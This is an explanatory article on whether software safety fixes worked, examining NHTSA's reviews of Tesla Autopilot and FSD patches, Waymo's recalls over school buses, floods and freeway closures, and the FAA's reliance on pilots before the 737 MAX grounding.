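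### Twenty crashes in patched cars

NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ24009, on April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22002. It gave its reasons in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and expanded on them in a May 6 letter to Tesla. The agency had already identified 20 crashes in cars that had the new software installed when they crashed, and it listed no injuries among them.

The crashes in patched cars were divided among the three groups in almost the same proportions as the earlier ones.

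| Type of crash | In the investigation | In patched cars |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Low traction | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Steering override | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

If the patch had worked much better on one kind of crash than on the others, that kind should have become a smaller share of the total. The table shows no such shift, but 20 crashes are too few to rule it out. If the patch had halved override crashes and changed nothing else, a sample of 20 would still have about a one-in-eight chance of containing five or more of them. The table also could not reveal a patch that reduced all three kinds equally, because their shares would stay the same.

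NHTSA also tested the patch itself at its vehicle research center. Staff covered the cabin camera, compared cars with the old and new software, and found no difference in when the sequence of driver warnings began. This is worrying because a driver can cover the camera to avoid monitoring. But NHTSA described the tests as preliminary, and they do not show whether the patch made a difference with the camera uncovered or at later stages of the warning sequence.

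The single-pull option was the only one of the five changes aimed at override crashes, but it was off by default on cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on, so it had no effect if they didn't know about it. Drivers could turn it off again just as easily, even while the car was moving.

Tesla had also altered the remedy after releasing it, changing the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation and the period over which the car samples the driver's behavior. These changes may have been improvements, but they mean that the remedy was not one fixed piece of software, so the results of testing the December version might not apply to the car someone was driving in April.

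NHTSA also asked why two other updates were not part of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic must turn. Both related to conditions the agency had investigated and raised with Tesla before the recall. NHTSA asked what reduction in crashes Tesla had expected from each update, what reduction it had seen, and whether Tesla intended to file a recall for them.

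Leaving them out affects how the recall is evaluated, as well as the paperwork. If low-traction crashes fell in 2024, the hydroplaning update would be a more likely cause than larger warning text, but someone who simply compared crashes before and after December 2023 would credit the recall.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, took the letter as proof that the recall had done little. He said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with. The optional setting and the covered-camera test support his view that the changes were modest, but they do not show how many crashes the changes prevented. NHTSA had not reached a conclusion on that when it wrote the letter.

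### Installation and effect

Tesla installed the patch on nearly all the recalled cars. In its first quarterly report to NHTSA, in May 2024, it listed 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars as remedied, or 90 percent. By January 2026 the number had risen to 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent.

The 98.8 percent figure counts cars rather than crashes, and some of those cars may not have every part of the remedy active. Tesla told owners of newer cars that a vehicle running the December software or later "has been remedied" and that they need do nothing more. A car can therefore count toward the figure even if its owner never turned on the single-pull option. A workshop recall for a cracked part has less of this problem, because a mechanic who replaces the part has usually removed the fault.

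To judge the patch's effect on crashes, NHTSA needs to know how many there would have been without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that unpatched cars had one relevant crash for every 10 million miles on Autopilot, and that patched cars then drove 300 million miles. If the patch made no difference, the expected number of crashes would be 30. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the chance of each possible total, gives about a 4 percent chance of 20 or fewer crashes by luck alone. Twenty crashes would therefore be fairly good evidence that the patch had helped.

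But the result depends heavily on the mileage. If the patched cars had driven 250 million miles, the old software would be expected to produce 25 crashes, and there would be about a 19 percent chance of seeing 20 or fewer even if the patch had no effect. At 150 million miles, the expected number would be only 15, so 20 crashes would be more than expected from the old software. Even in the favorable case of 30 expected crashes, the size of the benefit would remain uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true average, given a count of 20, is about 12 to 31, which corresponds to anything from a 60 percent reduction to none.

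A rough comparison of the public figures favors Tesla. In the second round of its crash review, NHTSA placed 216 crashes from about one year in the three groups. At that rate, more than 70 would have occurred in the four and a half months between the patch's release and the opening of the recall query, but the agency had found 20 in patched cars.

Some of that difference may be real, but the comparison is too crude to rely on. Cars received the patch at different times, so many ran the old software for part of the period. NHTSA's count was preliminary, and companies may report crashes late. The hydroplaning update may also have contributed. Nobody outside Tesla and the agency knows how many miles people drove on Autopilot in either period.

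NHTSA asked Tesla for those miles for every week after December 12, 2023, divided into miles driven with Autopilot on and the remedy installed, with Autopilot on and no remedy, and with Autopilot off. It also requested monthly figures back to January 2021 for comparison. For each part of the remedy, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had calculated a predicted percentage reduction in crashes, how it had tested the design on people, and what it had found. It also asked how many cars had the single-pull option switched on. NHTSA requested this evidence five months after the remedy's release, whereas a regulator with power of prior approval could have demanded roughly the same evidence beforehand.

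Tesla had until July 1, 2024, to answer or risk civil penalties of up to about $136 million. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) extended the deadline to August 28 for seven of the 17 questions, including those on the design of all five parts and on the updates outside the recall. NHTSA then allowed another week for the attachments about those updates because of technical trouble with its new online portal. The deadline for the mileage figures did not change. Tesla could ask for its answers to be kept confidential, and they do not appear to be public.

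The recall query has lasted longer than the investigation that led to it. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a list kept by a third-party website, still showed the query as open in 2026. As of early December 2026, almost three years after Tesla released the patch, NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding on whether the patch worked.

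## Failures after the patch in Full Self-Driving and Waymo cars

Cases newer than the Autopilot recall show more clearly how a patch can fall short. They involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver must supervise, and the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo owns its cars and knows which software each one runs, so it can be sure that a patch has reached the whole fleet. Even so, its cars have repeated some of the behavior that its patches were meant to correct.

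### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Low sun, fog or dust can blind a camera, so when Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it wrote software to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. Tesla sent this software, called the degradation detection system, to existing cars as an update. The warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the driver to take over.

NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) in October 2024, after four reported crashes of cars using FSD in poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle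 ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. When Tesla later analyzed the nine crashes, it found that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had been running it.

The patch therefore addressed only part of the problem at best. Even if it would have prevented all three crashes that Tesla counted as affected, the other six would still have happened. It might not have prevented all three, because an alert that comes one second earlier may not leave enough time to brake. Nine crashes are too few to predict what share of future crashes the update would influence. But Tesla had every reason to present the update favorably, and it still counted only a third of the known crashes as affected.

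The update may also have reached only part of the fleet. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it. Tesla had not released the update as a recall remedy, so it did not have to file progress reports on the installation.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) and widened it from about 2.4 million cars to 3,203,754. NHTSA expressed concern about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated," and added six recent incidents that might be related. Tesla had told the agency that limitations in its internal data and labeling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so there could have been more than nine crashes.

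NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in a letter of July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern a trade-off found in any warning system. Engineers must choose how strong the signs of poor visibility have to be before the software alerts the driver. Raising that threshold reduces how often the software warns or brakes when nothing is wrong, but it also makes the software miss more real cases.

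Suppose, using invented figures, that glare or fog impairs the cameras on 100 of 10,000 trips. A sensitive setting might catch 90 of those trips and raise false alarms on 500 others. A less sensitive setting might cut the false alarms to 100 but catch only 70 of the impaired trips, so it would miss 30 instead of 10. Most owners would think the software had improved, because they would see far fewer false alarms and would rarely encounter the conditions in which it now failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of this kind for two versions of its detection software. It also asked what trade-offs Tesla had observed when it reduced false braking in updates since April 2023.

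In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asked why Tesla made this change and what tests it had done on drivers' ability to recognize that they needed to intervene. A gentler alert might make sense if it appears earlier and more often, but a driver who is looking away is less likely to notice it. If one update improves detection and another makes the alert easier to miss, the driver may be no better protected than before.

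The agency also asked Tesla to define "regressions," a term that appears often in the company's internal documents on system performance. In software engineering, a regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. Comparing how versions performed in fog or glare would show whether Tesla's updates had steadily improved the system or sometimes made it worse.

Software may not be able to solve the whole problem. If a camera cannot see through dust, an update can make the car warn the driver sooner or switch FSD off, but it cannot supply the distance measurements that a radar would have made. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting," which it claimed eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA asked which hardware versions could use it and which had it active. The agency also demanded the records behind an internal Tesla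 document titled "Radar Saves Us," which it considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras.

Tesla has been more confident in public. NHTSA quoted 15 statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they matched what the system can do. One was Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." NHTSA also asked for mileage and for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update, as it had in the Autopilot recall query. Tesla had until August 12, 2026, to respond.

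### Red lights after the 2023 recall

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation of FSD, PE25012, this time into traffic violations. NHTSA listed 58 incidents among about 2.9 million cars, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the reports, according to Carrier Management (2025), a Tesla approached a red light, continued into the intersection and collided with other vehicles. Tesla released an FSD update the same week and did not immediately comment.

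Tesla had recalled FSD Beta in February 2023 (23V-085) over its behavior at intersections, among other things. The behavior covered by the new investigation only partly overlaps with the behavior covered by that recall, so the investigation does not by itself prove that the earlier patch failed.

| Situation | NHTSA's concern in 2023 | NHTSA's concern in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Driving through when the light had been yellow for some time | Driving through a red light |
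| Stop signs | How long the car stood still | Not singled out in the description of the problem |
| Changes in speed limit | How the car adjusted its speed | Not singled out in the description of the problem |
| Lanes | Going straight on from a turn-only lane | Driving against the direction of traffic |

techyes' *Tesla nhtsa investigation full self driving traffic safety violations* gives more detail. Some cars stopped at a red light but did not remain stopped, and others entered the opposite lane during or after a turn. The overlap may also be wider than the table suggests, because in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) the agency set out to assess how FSD responds to signs and lane markings as well as signals.

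If the 2023 patch had failed, cars with the new software would have kept making the same errors at about the same rate. For traffic lights, Tesla changed how the car decides whether to brake or continue at a yellow light. A car that misjudges a yellow light may cross on red, so some of the 2025 cases could be the old fault. But a car that waits at a red light and then starts too soon has made a different mistake, which the 2023 change was not designed to prevent.

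With a regression, the error would instead become rare after the 2023 patch and then return in a later version. To detect this, NHTSA would need each version's error rate per intersection crossed. It can't calculate those rates from a total of 58 incidents, and Tesla has changed the software many times since the recall, reaching version 13.2.1 by December 2024.

Driving against traffic was not among the four concerns of 2023, so it is best treated as a different fault. The red-light cases remain open, and the public evidence does not establish either a failed fix or a regression. The recall covered only the four behaviors Tesla promised to correct, and a car can improve on all four while still making other dangerous errors at the same intersections.

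### School buses and an incomplete fix

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update dated August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had long caused no known problems near school buses. After the update, the software could wrongly classify a Waymo waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus. The car would then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

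This was a regression, and it arose because a change to one part of the software altered the effect of another part that Waymo had left alone. Testing only the new prediction method could have missed it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, also shows how quickly the company reacted:

- On September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded too early. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
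- In October, its engineers found the cause while analyzing a rise in such events.
- On October 30, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule.
- Between November 5 and 17, after validating the correction, Waymo installed it on all affected vehicles.
- On December 2, the company's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first known case. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

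NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. NHTSA noted that the car passed close to students who were getting off. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations. Five of them occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Those five don't clearly show that the patch failed, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may have been running the old version. The old version is less likely to explain another incident, which the district said occurred on December 1, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

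The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when students arrive and leave. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company by email whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall but declined to suspend service. It believed the fix was sufficient and had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

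On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the remedy. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's opening document, says the total number of incidents is not public.

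The patch may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the patched cars had been on the road for almost a year when the query opened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there were 10 incidents a month before the patch and three a month afterwards. Two months at the old rate would give 20 incidents and ten months at the new rate would give 30, so 60 percent would come after a patch that had cut the rate by 70 percent. Waymo's fleet also grew during 2026, which would add incidents even if each car behaved the same.

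Still, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company had presented the problem as solved, so the fix was incomplete. Either the patch did not remove the fault in every situation, or another fault, such as failing to recognize the bus at all, leads to the same violation. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This may mean that later updates worked better than the original remedy. But a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation, and schools are closed for part of the period.

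Missing updates cannot explain Waymo's failures after the patch, because the company had updated every affected car within 12 days. Tesla had not reached that coverage two years after the Autopilot recall.

### Keeping cars away from floods

When a company has no patch ready, it can restrict where and when its vehicles drive. Waymo did this on April 20, 2026, after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be impassable, but the car slowed down and kept going.

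The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving in conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged these limits as an interim remedy and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the actual remedy, which was still under development that May.

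The restriction makes a car less likely to encounter deep water, but it does not change what the car does when it encounters it. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how well Waymo can predict where roads will flood. A burst water main on a dry day could expose the same fault.

For a short period, such limits can be safer than a hurried patch. Waymo applied them within hours and can check from its own records whether the cars stay within them. A software correction takes longer to verify, because engineers must show that the car now distinguishes a puddle from a flood and stops in a safe place. However, the limits leave passengers without rides in bad weather.

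Tesla would find it harder to do the same with FSD because owners decide where and when to drive. The company could program FSD not to operate in fog or glare, but without outside weather data, FSD would have to recognize those conditions using the detection software that NHTSA doubts.

### Freeway driving

Waymo also used restrictions to deal with freeway construction zones, and the results show the risk of lifting them too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the earlier events, and news reports on a later recall cover the rest.

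| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June |
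| June 16–29 | | Waymo installed new software and began to resume freeway service on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Entered closed lanes eight times | Waymo changed the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed for construction | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 |

The June software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also added ways for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The company told reporters at the time that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had notified regulators itself, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

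The eight entries in October and early November are the best evidence in any of these cases that a fix failed. They involved the same kind of road and much the same error, and they happened months after Waymo updated every driverless car. The June patch may have prevented many other entries, since nobody outside the company knows how often its cars passed construction zones correctly. But it did not make the cars reliable enough to justify letting them back on freeways.

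Evidence on the change of November 6 is less certain. The change was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes," according to the recall filing quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). By the filing's dates, three more cars entered closed lanes within days. However, the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three entries on Highway 101 to November 5, the day before the change. If that date is right, those entries are not evidence of whether the change worked. The filing is probably more reliable, because Waymo has the cars' records and the filing counts the three in addition to the eight earlier ones.

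California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted faster than NHTSA could have. Waymo needs a state permit to run driverless cars, and the DMV added a freeway restriction to that permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard." NHTSA said in 2016 that it could not immediately halt that kind of danger without a new statute. The state's restriction also puts the burden on Waymo, since it will stay in place until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

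Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere, although the DMV's order applied only in California. The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" and stressed that the entries on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On November 19 it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that staying off freeways is the only remedy so far.

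The other recall Waymo filed that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished installing the update for this fault on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company had therefore already patched this fault when it filed the recall, but for the fault in the first recall it could only keep its cars away from the danger.

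### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo answers criticism of these failures by citing its overall safety record. It says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers) and 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Axios). If these figures are even roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road because of one fault could lead to more injuries, since many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. That supports the narrower response of keeping the cars off freeways but allowing them on city streets.

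Waymo's total crash figures are much weaker evidence about any one patch. Its cars were covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, and only a small part of that involved stopped school buses. The cars could handle those encounters badly without much effect on the total number of crashes, especially since most violations harm nobody. A more relevant comparison is how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed that information in December 2025 and still decided on a recall.

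Averages also don't show how software errors repeat across cars. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the mistake usually affects one car. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, others can too, as when three entered the same closure on Highway 101.

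## Flying the 737 MAX while its software fix was being written

Waymo kept its cars away from floods and closed lanes until it had a better fix, but the FAA could not do the same with the 737 MAX. MCAS could act whenever pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps up, which is a normal part of the climb after takeoff, so no limit on routes or weather would have avoided the fault. The agency could either ground the aircraft or rely on pilots to stop the fault when it appeared, and it relied on pilots for the 19 weeks between the two crashes.

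### From crash to directive in nine days

After the Lion Air crash of October 29, 2018, Indonesian investigators recovered the flight data recorder and shared a preliminary analysis with the FAA on November 4. It showed false readings of the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), unusual movements of the stabilizer, and several cockpit warnings at once. The FAA and Boeing found that the stabilizer movements matched repeated activation of MCAS. The FAA says it made a preliminary risk assessment on November 5 and decided that it had to order urgent action.

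Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the fault on November 6, and the FAA issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-23-51 the next day. The directive changed what pilots had to do but did not change the software. If the stabilizer moved without a command and any of nine other signs appeared, such as a shaking control column or disagreeing airspeed readings, the crew had to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The main step was to flip two cutout switches, which disabled MCAS by shutting down the electric motor that moves the stabilizer.

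The FAA called the directive an interim action and told Boeing to change the flight-control software. From then on, the fleet's safety depended on pilots following a procedure that was meant to last only until the patch arrived.

Neither the bulletin nor the directive named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft of the directive, then removed it. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, explained why to Congress in answers reproduced in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. He wrote that pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, so the unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. He also wrote that the FAA wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer rather than troubleshoot MCAS.

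That reasoning makes sense for a crew with seconds to act, but less sense for pilots studying the directive on the ground, who had time to learn why the stabilizer might keep moving. After many requests from airlines, Boeing did send them a technical description of MCAS on November 10, and most 737 MAX pilots learned from it that the function existed.

### One recovery as evidence

The FAA based its trust in pilots largely on one flight, the aircraft's previous trip, when the same kind of false reading had triggered the same stabilizer movements. That crew used the cutout switches and flew safely to their planned destination. The FAA concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures.

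The flight showed that recovery was possible, but not how often crews would manage it. The next crew to face the fault crashed after MCAS activated more than 20 times. Anyone judging how the average crew would do in November 2018 therefore had one success and one failure as evidence.

The successful flight was also weaker evidence than it looked. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS by using the trim switches to take the load off the control column. Indonesia's investigators found in their final report of October 2019 that the crews of both flights, including the crew that survived, first pulled back on the column and did not consistently trim out the forces.

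Boeing had further reason for doubt because, in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but told the House Transportation Committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA.

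Boeing and the FAA gave the committee similar answers about this test. Michael Teal, the 737 MAX's chief project engineer, said he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. Dickson said the FAA had known that an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots already train for. The test measured how long a pilot needs to recognize the problem, and neither answer addressed that.

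Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with automation, told the committee that the directive's weak point was that pilots might not recognize an MCAS failure. She argued that the failure would look considerably different to a crew from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the directive's long list of possible symptoms did not help pilots identify it. The directive also required no training. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had not accounted for the many simultaneous warnings when it assumed pilots would respond in four seconds.

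Boeing defended the principle behind the stopgap when its representatives met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, on November 27. A Boeing official said that the function and the trained pilot were both "part of the system," so a single failed sensor was not a single point of failure. Airliner designs do rely on pilots to handle many faults. But Boeing's argument depends on the pilot being trained, and a union official replied that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane."

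### The estimate of 15 crashes

On December 3, nearly four weeks after the directive, the FAA completed a numerical estimate of the danger. It used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a standard way of predicting how many accidents a known fault will cause. For a fault like this one, the core of the calculation is a product of three quantities:

expected crashes = fleet exposure × rate of sensor failure × share of crews that fail to recover

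Exposure is the amount of flying the fleet will do. The FAA assumed a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of 30 years, and one crew in 100 failing to recover. It also assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board, along with five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. On these assumptions, it estimated more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS.

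The House Transportation Committee made the estimate public at a hearing on December 11, 2019. Accounts of it differ. Good Morning America gave the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would mean a crash every three years rather than every two. Accounts also differ on whether the estimate assumed the directive was in force, which affects how to judge the directive. A Dow Jones report, republished as ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019), described the estimate as the risk without the agency's intervention, while the committee's report gives it as the risk that remained even with the directive in force.

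The committee's reading is more likely to be right. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) describes the 99 percent success rate as the share of crews that could comply with the directive and react within ten seconds. If that description is accurate, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes already included the directive's benefit.

The number assumes the software would stay unchanged for 30 years, which nobody planned, so it is a weaker case for grounding than it sounds. When the estimated risk exceeds its guidelines, the FAA calculates how soon a fix must arrive to bring the risk back within them. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so the chance of a crash before then mattered most.

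The published figures allow a rough estimate of that chance. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years. If crews fail to recover from one dangerous sensor failure in 100, 15 crashes in that time imply about 1,500 such failures, or roughly one a year for every 100 aircraft. Allowing for new deliveries, the fleet would have averaged about 370 aircraft in the eight months from the directive to July 2019. The table keeps the rate of sensor failure fixed and changes only the assumed share of failures from which crews do not recover.

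| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of at least one crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 23% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 73% |

Under the FAA's assumption, flying until the patch was ready carried about a 3 percent chance of another crash. Officials might have thought that tolerable for eight months, although it is a high risk for a modern airliner. If one crew in ten failed, the chance was nearly one in four, and if half of them failed, another crash was likely. The decision to keep flying depended almost entirely on the share of crews that would fail, which nobody had measured.

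The little evidence available in December 2018 suggested a higher failure rate. If only one crew in 100 would fail, there was a 2 percent chance that at least one of the two Lion Air crews would. This does not prove the rate was higher, because the FAA examined those flights only after a crash, and other crews might have handled the fault without attracting attention. But it was a reason to calculate the risk for several failure rates rather than one. The House committee called the 99 percent success rate a gross overestimate, citing the Boeing test pilot's failure in the simulator.

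The Transportation Department's inspector general identified the same weakness in a 2023 review. According to 2LT, the review found that the FAA lacked "quantifiable human factors data, such as pilot reactions to non-normal situations," and had not updated the order underlying its risk assessments in over a decade. HSToday reports that the inspector general also found that the FAA's steps after the accidents followed its risk assessment process. Both findings can be true because staff could follow the procedure correctly and still get a misleading answer if one of the inputs was a guess.

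### Why the FAA did not ground the fleet

An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on December 11, 2018, and the aircraft stayed in service. It is unclear how far up the agency the estimate was reported. Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee investigators that he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. The FAA would not tell the committee who else knew about the analysis.

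Dickson defended the decision in two ways when he was questioned a year later. One was that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident at the time. His later written answers undercut this. He acknowledged that the agency knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. He also wrote that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already determined that the permanent remedy was a change to MCAS. The FAA therefore knew enough to order a redesign, although the full investigation took another year.

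In his other defense, Dickson conceded that the estimate showed an unacceptable level of risk but pointed to the directive as the FAA's response, according to Good Morning America. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) reports his testimony that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. That would be a good defense if the estimate of 15 crashes left out the directive's effect. If the committee is right that the estimate already included it, Dickson was relying on a measure that the FAA had found inadequate over the long run.

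Bahrami's defense was more direct. When asked, he agreed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait while it relied on pilots to prevent a catastrophic failure. He said pilots are part of the system and the FAA depends on them in many other situations.

The committee wrote its severe report knowing about the second crash. In late 2018 the FAA had one accident, a plausible cause, a procedure that had worked at least once, and a manufacturer promising a quick repair. But it had options between grounding the fleet and letting it fly with a revised checklist. It could have required training on MCAS failures, as Endsley suggested, or stopped new aircraft from entering service with the old software. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which brought the world fleet to 387 and increased the exposure term in the FAA's own calculation.

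### The fix slips

At the November 27 meeting, a Boeing official told the pilots' union that the company would finalize its changes to MCAS within "maybe six weeks-ish," or by early January 2019. Within days, the FAA was working with an estimate of July, about six months later. The argument for accepting the risk in the meantime depended on the wait being short.

The risk of a crash builds up the longer the wait for a fix. If a fleet of fixed size has a 3 percent chance of a crash in eight months, it has about twice that in 16 months. An interim measure that is defensible for six weeks may not be defensible for most of a year, so a later delivery date is a reason to reconsider whether the aircraft should fly. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that the FAA did so when the date moved.

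The FAA was still learning how MCAS worked during this period. According to The Columbian, the inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air accident, and that the agency began asking Boeing detailed questions in early January. By then the FAA had issued the directive and estimated the risk. A draft review of February 8 found that Boeing had complied with FAA rules in certifying MCAS, but this did not establish whether the aircraft was safe to fly as it stood.

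Boeing and the FAA were also negotiating about training for the revised software. On January 30 Boeing proposed the lowest level of training, which consists only of reading. It maintained that the differences MCAS made between the 737 MAX and the previous generation did not affect flight safety. The FAA agreed on March 1 to evaluate this proposal but warned that the software might not qualify, because reading alone is acceptable only if a pilot who forgets the material can still fly safely. It scheduled simulator tests in Miami for March 13.

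In a briefing on February 14, Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off."

### The second crash and the grounding order

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff. The directive had been in force for four months and MCAS was public knowledge, so the accident was a direct test of the stopgap. In its 2020 review, the FAA found from flight-recorder data that neither the Lion Air nor the Ethiopian crew could manage the stabilizer's movement and the many cockpit effects of the failed sensor.

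The procedure itself also came into question. Once a crew has used the cutout switches, they must move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, and even a correct checklist can fail if they cannot do this in time. The FAA later required Boeing to analyze and test the force needed to turn the wheel, because of concerns about the role of wheel forces in the accidents.

The FAA had assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to handle a dangerous sensor failure, and the second crash made that assumption much harder to defend. The world fleet had grown from about 240 aircraft to 387 between the accidents. By the same rough arithmetic as before, that much flying would produce about one dangerous sensor failure, so the FAA's assumption implied only about a 1 percent chance of a crash. One sensor failure did lead to a crash, although a single event is weak evidence of how often sensors fail.

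Regulators disagreed about what to do while the cause was uncertain. On March 11, the FAA told foreign authorities that it had no data to draw conclusions from. By March 12, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft."

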